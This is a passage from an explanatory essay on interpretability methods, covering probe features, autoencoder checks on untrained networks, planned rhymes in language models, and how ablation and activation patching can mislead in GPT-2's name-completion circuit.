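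Alignment does not measure how active a feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.5 and an activation of 0.1 adds 0.05 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.1 and an activation of 4 adds 0.4. Tiwari and colleagues therefore also selected features by their contribution to the score. The table gives averages for sets of 16 features.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
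|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features that contribute most to the probe's score also affect the answers most. Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18% of answers, hardly more than removing those 16 features did. The truth probe therefore reads information that the model uses. The study's title fits a narrower result, that a feature's alignment with a probe poorly predicts its effect on the model.

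It is also doubtful whether the behaviour is lying. In a breakdown of 800 statements, the model initially answered "True" to 710. Its answers were factually correct 40% of the time, but would never have been correct if it had followed the instruction perfectly. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way. This is partly because there were few "False" answers to change, but a larger share of the "True" answers also changed (12%, compared with 4% of the "False" ones). Removing the features seems to reduce a general tendency to answer "True", and it did not make the model more accurate.

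These results come from one small study of one model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task. Shared features might matter more or less in other settings.

### The same tools on untrained networks

If a tool finds convincing features in a network that has learned nothing, finding them in a trained network is weaker evidence that the network learned them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies of those models with random weights.

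A language model scored the features automatically. It read passages in which a feature was active and wrote a description of the feature. It was then given passages with certain words marked, and used the description to judge whether the marks correctly showed where the feature was active. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, which had 6.9 billion weights, but the random versions scored noticeably lower in the smallest, which had 70 million.

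As a negative control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a fresh random vector each time a word occurred, so that "dog" had no consistent representation. The scores then fell nearly to chance. This suggests that random networks do so well because even random weights process "dog" fairly consistently. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost perpendicular, so many words can have their own nearly separate directions without training, and an autoencoder can find them.

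A feature for "dog" in a network with random weights is interpretable, and the description "active on the word dog" predicts the feature's activity well. But the network cannot predict text, so it cannot be using the feature to do so. A good description is therefore not evidence that a network uses a feature, or even that training produced it.

Features in trained networks are less empty than those in random networks. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activate each feature. In random networks, most features responded to one word or a few, in early and late layers alike. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected if they represent more abstract properties. The scores don't reflect this difference because "active on the word dog" is as easy to check as a description of something abstract.

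The nearly random autoencoders that Shi and colleagues mention, from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), test whether the score depends on having found the right directions, whereas a random network tests whether the features reflect training. Neither control shows whether a network uses a feature, and testing that still requires an intervention.

### A planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

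Some features pass that test. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, finishes a rhyming couplet. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model writes one token at a time, so it could have chosen the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written the line to lead up to it.

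The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. This is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate the computation of a network's layers instead of reconstructing its activations. They worked backwards from "rabbit" to the features that contributed to it, and found that some were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. There were features for "rabbit" and for "habit", another possible rhyme.

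Being able to read a future word from a model's activations does not show that the model is planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict what the model will write several steps ahead even though the model isn't planning.

Lindsey and colleagues therefore changed the features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed to fit. In another test, they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem. They tried this at different positions, and the final word changed only when they did it at the line break.

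They also injected the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 other poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began with the silver moon casting its light, and its second line originally ended in "night". With "green" injected, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". With "rabbit" injected, it wrote about the light falling on the path of a lone white rabbit. In a poem about rain, the "rabbit" feature produced a line ending in "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

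These experiments support different claims. Suppressing "rabbit" interferes with a feature where it was already active, so it is evidence that the model was using that feature in this poem. Injecting "green" is a form of steering. The 70% result shows that a planned-word feature at the line break can determine how the line is built, but not how often the model makes such plans for itself. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

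The change in the earlier words is the most informative result, because we would not expect a feature that only raised the probability of "rabbit" at the end to change the words before it.

### Rhyming in other models

Whether other models do the same seems to depend on their size. Hanna and Ameisen studied five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They distinguish forward planning, in which a representation of a future word makes the model write that word later, from backward planning, in which the representation also shapes the words in between.

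The first experiments tested a very short plan. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant", a model has to write "an" first. The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest was right in more than 80% of the cases that required "an". In the models that succeeded, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and setting them to zero made "an" less likely. Where a model had failed, multiplying these features by five often corrected the mistake, while multiplying random features did not help.

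Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning with couplets. The 14-billion-weight model rhymed about 60% of the time, but mostly through a different mechanism. Near the end of the second line, features that signal the approaching end caused the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet, the larger models ended the second line on the new sound about 40% of the time, but the words before it fitted the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models therefore showed forward planning, in that they carried the sound ahead, but little backward planning.

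Studies of more models also find signs of planning, but they disagree on how common it is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that linear probes can read the coming rhyme better at the line break than at later positions. Within the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, however, this advantage was clear only in the largest model. The probe results alone do not show that the models use the information at the line break.

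The small models differ most from Haiku. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) repeated the suppress-and-inject experiment on four of them, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. In almost every case, only intervening at the last position before the rhyme changed it, because a feature there can act directly on the next word. When Jacopin injected a word at the line break, with the whole line still to be written, it became the first word of that line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end did not change.

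Jacopin picked features by the words they promote, which could miss a feature that represents a plan. He therefore replaced the entire activation at the line break, in every layer, with the activation from a poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. If the plan had been at the line break in any form, the patch should have transferred it. The patch left the last word of the previous line untouched, so it would not affect a model that gets the rhyme sound from that word, as the Qwen3 models do.

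Jacopin thinks the result limits how far the Haiku finding extends but does not refute it. By his count, small models rhyme in 78% of cases when the prompt includes suitable example lines, so they apparently do not need a plan at the line break to rhyme. The absence of such a plan in small models does not affect the evidence that Haiku used one for "rabbit".

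## A language-model circuit where removal and replacement both mislead

Interventions are better evidence of use than probes, but they can also mislead. Removing a part that a network uses may change almost nothing, and replacing activations along a direction that the network ignores may change its answer. Researchers have found both problems in one small circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model uses this circuit to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

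### How GPT-2 small finds the name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this completion to 26 attention heads in seven groups. Together the heads find the names, rule out the one that occurs twice and output the other. Five of the groups do most of this:

1. At "went", the word after the first "John", two previous-token heads store the information that the preceding word was "John".
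2. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Four induction heads use the stored information to attend to "went". Both groups record where the first "John" stood.
3. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and pass on that position and, with less effect, the name itself. This steers the next group away from "John".
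4. Also at "to", three name movers attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The other two groups are harder to explain. Two negative name movers lower the score of whichever name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. Eight backup name movers do little until the regular name movers are removed.

A language model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The average over 100,000 sentences of this kind was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of $e^{3.56} \approx 35$ to 1 in favour of the right name.

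To find the heads that affect the output directly, the researchers ran the model on a matching sentence with three unrelated names. They patched one head's output from that sentence into the original run, but only along the direct route to the final scores, while all other heads kept their original outputs. The three name movers, in layers 9 and 10, stood out. They then worked backwards in the same way to find the heads that control where the name movers attend.

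To measure the contribution of the whole circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. This average preserves the information that a name belongs there but not which name. The 26 heads in the circuit alone produced 87% of the original logit difference. But the circuit is incomplete. A search for gaps found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 logits.

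### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues found that removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4, though it should have ruined the answer if those heads copy "Mary" to the output. Other heads compensated for the removal, as the eight backups now pushed towards "Mary" and the negative name movers pushed against it less, with one even pushing towards it.

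A toy example shows how this hides a head's contribution. Suppose the score for "Mary" is 4. One head contributes 3 and the rest of the network contributes 1. Two backup heads contribute nothing while that head works, but each contributes 1 if it is removed.

| Removed | Score for "Mary" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 |
| The head | 3 | 1 |
| Both backups | 4 | 0 |
| The head and both backups | 1 | 3 |

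A researcher who removed only the head would conclude that it contributes 1 point, and one who removed only the backups would conclude that they are irrelevant. Removing all three heads reveals the missing 2 points, but not which heads normally contribute them, because the loss would also be 3 if the backups normally contributed all 3 points and the head compensated only when they were removed.

That requires a measurement in the undisturbed network. In a transformer, every head and layer adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes the final scores. A researcher can therefore calculate, without removing anything, how much a head's output adds to the score for "Mary", which is called the head's direct effect. In the toy case, the direct effect is 3 and the loss after ablation is 1, so the other heads have made up for 2.

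Measuring direct effects can also mislead, because it misses heads that work through other heads. A duplicate-token head adds almost nothing directly to the score for "Mary", but the name movers depend on the information it provides. Ablation is still the better way to judge such heads.

In GPT-2 small, the name movers have large direct effects, and removing them does far more damage when the backups are removed too. Wang and colleagues tested this after blanking everything outside the circuit. Without the three name movers, the logit difference was 2.11, and removing six of the backups one by one lowered it to 0.81. The order of removal mattered too. With two name movers gone, removing the third raised the difference from 1.91 to 2.11, so a researcher who looked only at that step might think the third name mover was harmful.

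Backups are also hard to find by removing heads one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the other 141 heads by the effect of removing each from the intact model. A backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking heads by how much their importance grew after the name movers were removed raised the figure to 94%.

The name movers are therefore used but not needed, and here, unlike with the image classifiers, a single network shows both.

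### Three sources of self-repair

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues guessed that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to manage without them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-weight Google DeepMind model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general cause. They ablated whole attention layers while the model completed factual statements, such as one about the sport a player was known for. When they ablated middle layers, where the effect was strongest, changes elsewhere in the model restored about 70% of the lost score.

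Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several families of models running on ordinary text. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, and the prediction improved.

Some of this repair involves no other head taking over. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the running total by a factor $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the total shorter, which magnifies everything that remains. If the factor falls from $S$ to $S'$, the correct word's logit is $\ell$ and the removed head contributed $d$, the logit changes by

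$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell - \frac{S}{S'}\,d.$$

With $\ell = 15$, $d = 0.5$ and a ratio of just 1.02, the change is $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. A head that contributed 0.5 appears to contribute 0.21, although no other part of the network has responded. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

Apparent repair can also occur when a later unit opposes a head and that opposition disappears with the head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later unit responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. This looks like repair because the head's direct effect was 1. But the head's net contribution in the intact network was only 0.3, so in this case ablation measures the contribution correctly and the direct effect overstates it.

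*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair is opposition of this kind, already present in the intact model. The paper gives a rule for how a head's response depends on the size of the intervention. In the name-completion task, seven heads fit the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured where the repair came from in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. When ten heads that retrieve the answer were ablated, the total repair was 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.51 came from the rest of the network, excluding a set of heads known to suppress copied words. That figure may still include parts that only opposed the answer less, so it does not isolate true backups. The study also found repair in Pythia 410M when the heads still worked but their weights had been rounded to four bits, so self-repair can occur without ablating a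 head completely.

Whole layers can oppose each other too. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous one added. The cosine between the two contributions averages about −0.2, so if they are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. This happens on ordinary text with nothing removed from the model. It cannot explain the name movers, because GPT-2 is one of the two families that don't show this pattern.

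Self-repair in GPT-2 small may be a by-product rather than the backups' purpose, since nobody removes heads from a model during normal training or use. Rushing and Nanda note that the backups also copy names in other kinds of text. When they gave the backups the activations that the name movers normally read, the backups started copying names. One possible explanation is that several heads respond to the same signal that a name is due, and the first to act cancels the signal for the rest. Removing the first would then leave the signal in place for a later head. This explanation does not fit every head, since previous-token and induction heads do not seem to have backups.

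### Changing the answer through a silent path

Patching can make the opposite mistake and suggest that a network uses something it ignores. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that only copies its input. For an input $x$, its three hidden units have the values

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x),$$

and its output is $h_3 + 2h_2$, which equals $x$. The signal travels through $h_3$. The value of $h_1$ varies with the input, but nothing reads it. The output does depend on $h_2$, but $h_2$ is always 0.

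Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5. The hidden values are $(1, 0, 1)$ in the original run and $(5, 0, 5)$ in the other. To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, the researcher adds the part of the difference that lies along $v$:

$$h^{\text{patched}} = h + \big((h' - h)\cdot v\big)\,v.$$

The difference $(4, 0, 4)$ has a component of $(2, 2, 0)$ along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$. The patched values are therefore $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $1 + 2 \times 2 = 5$.

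| Patched | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$, each in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching along $(1, 1, 0)$ changes the output fully to its new value, just as patching $h_3$ does, although the network never uses $h_1$ or $h_2$ to copy its input. The direction combines the two units, so patching along it lets variation in $h_1$ change $h_2$, which the output depends on.

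Makelov and colleagues found something similar in the name-completion circuit. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which name's position to avoid, and the name movers in layers 9 and 10 take this signal as input. Layer 8's MLP, a layer of ordinary units that handles each word position separately, sits between them. Wang and colleagues had found that the model did well without this MLP.

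The researchers then used an optimisation method to find the single direction in this MLP that, when patched, did most to make the model answer as if "Mary" and "John" had swapped places in the opening clause. A successful patch makes the model avoid "Mary" and answer "John". The researchers tested this direction, and another in the running total just after layer 8, on sentences with new names and wording.

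| Patched | Fall in the logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Best direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Best direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole running total | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP has 3,072 units, but they feed into a running total with only 768 dimensions. At least 2,304 dimensions of the units' activity therefore have no effect on anything later, like $h_1$ in the toy network. Most of the patch's effect vanished when the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions. Patching the entire MLP made the model slightly more confident of "Mary". The direction in the running total passed both tests. (Nothing in the running total is disconnected from every later part, so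 there the researchers removed what the three name movers do not read.)

In the most informative control, the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. They could still find a direction that changed the model's behaviour, and its effect was even stronger. Finding such a direction is therefore not evidence that the MLP has learned anything about the order of names.

### Whether the silent path is an illusion

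Makelov and colleagues call the result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and regard such directions as a real feature of how networks represent things. Several of these researchers had helped develop the search method that Makelov and colleagues used.

They object that removing the disconnected part can also make a genuine direction look like an illusion. In the toy network, the output depends only on the part of the hidden values that lies along $(0, 2, 1)$. The part of $h_3$'s direction along that vector is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with that part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, so this test would wrongly class $h_3$ as an illusion.

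The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. According to Wu and colleagues, the original code stretches it back to length 1, and this makes the problem worse. But in a calculation that is in neither paper, the stretched part is $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$ and patching along it gives 5, so $h_3$ passes. $(1, 1, 0)$ also passes, because its connected part points the same way. With a single output there is only one connected direction, and patching along it always transfers the whole output, so the toy network is a poor place to judge the test. In GPT-2's MLP the connected part has up to 768 dimensions, and there the test did separate the two directions.

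The MLP patch has a real effect, even though it changed only 4.2% of answers. Wu and colleagues also think this result is too weak to need explaining, and they read it as a failure to find any structure. They point out that a 50% fall in the logit difference can mean almost nothing, for example when the probability of the right name goes from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 small starts from a much larger difference. If a typical difference of 3.5 falls by 46.7%, the odds in favour of "Mary" fall from about 33:1 to about 6:1.

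Their objection to a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues had also found directions in GPT-2 XL that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, but they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. A direction fitted that way may only force one particular answer.

A deeper disagreement concerns what counts as a part of the network. In the toy network, patching along $(1, -1, 0)$ changes the output from 1 to −3. This is consistent with the network containing two opposing signals, one along $(1, 1, 0)$ and one along $(1, -1, 0)$, that cancel for every real input. Makelov and colleagues accept that their description depends on treating $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ as the natural parts. They consider cancelling signals unlikely in GPT-2, because the same argument would place them in almost every MLP between two communicating heads.

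Patching in the MLP's complete activations from the swapped sentence did not move the answer towards "John", so on balance this layer does not carry the position signal to the name movers. Whether it contains signals that cancel each other out is still unknown. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that such disputes are hard to resolve because, in a real network, nobody knows independently which interventions worked for the right reason.

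### Keeping activations within their normal range

No input to the toy network produces the patched values $(3, 2, 1)$, because $h_2$ is always 0 and $h_1$ always equals $h_3$. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many common interventions push activations outside the range that real inputs produce. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate pathways that are normally inactive.

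For ablation, Rushing and Nanda advise against setting outputs to zero, because doing so changes the length of the running total the most. Substituting output from another text usually keeps the length closer to normal. Another option is to hold the final rescaling at its original value, which removes that source of apparent repair. For patching, Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for a direction in the running total, because every signal at that word position must pass through it. A direction found there is less likely to depend on a path that the signal normally bypasses.

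Checking each unit separately can miss combinations of values that never occur together. For example, if the toy network's inputs range from 0 to 5, then 3 is a normal value for $h_1$ and 1 is a normal value for $h_3$, but no input produces both. Patching a whole unit or layer can also create such combinations, such as $(5, 0, 1)$ in the table.

Changing the sentence instead of the network avoids the problem. If GPT-2 small rules out whichever name occurs twice, repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose "John" more often. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gave the milk away. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John, it did so in only 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the increase. This supports the proposed rule using only activations that real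 text produces, though it cannot show which heads carry out the rule.

### Sudden loss and growing up without

GPT-2's backups respond within a single run, without any learning. A squirrel monkey that grew up without stripes had years to develop other wiring for whatever stripes do in other monkeys, if they do anything. Its depth vision could therefore be as poor a guide to what stripes contribute there as the 5% loss was to what the name movers contribute.

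Experiments on other animals show how much the timing of a loss can matter. Hu and colleagues describe zebra finches that stopped singing normally as soon as experimenters silenced one brain region, but recovered their song after permanent damage to the same region. Sudden silencing is not necessarily the more accurate test of what a region does, since it may also disrupt other regions that normally receive its signals. Hu and colleagues also describe experiments on mice preparing to move. When experimenters briefly silenced one side of the cortex, its activity recovered quickly, but when they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Silencing both sides is like removing the name movers and their backups together.

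No comparable experiment exists for the stripes, because nobody can remove them from an adult monkey while leaving its cells, their tuning and their connections unchanged. Silencing the cells in a patch of striped cortex would remove their signals as well as their arrangement.
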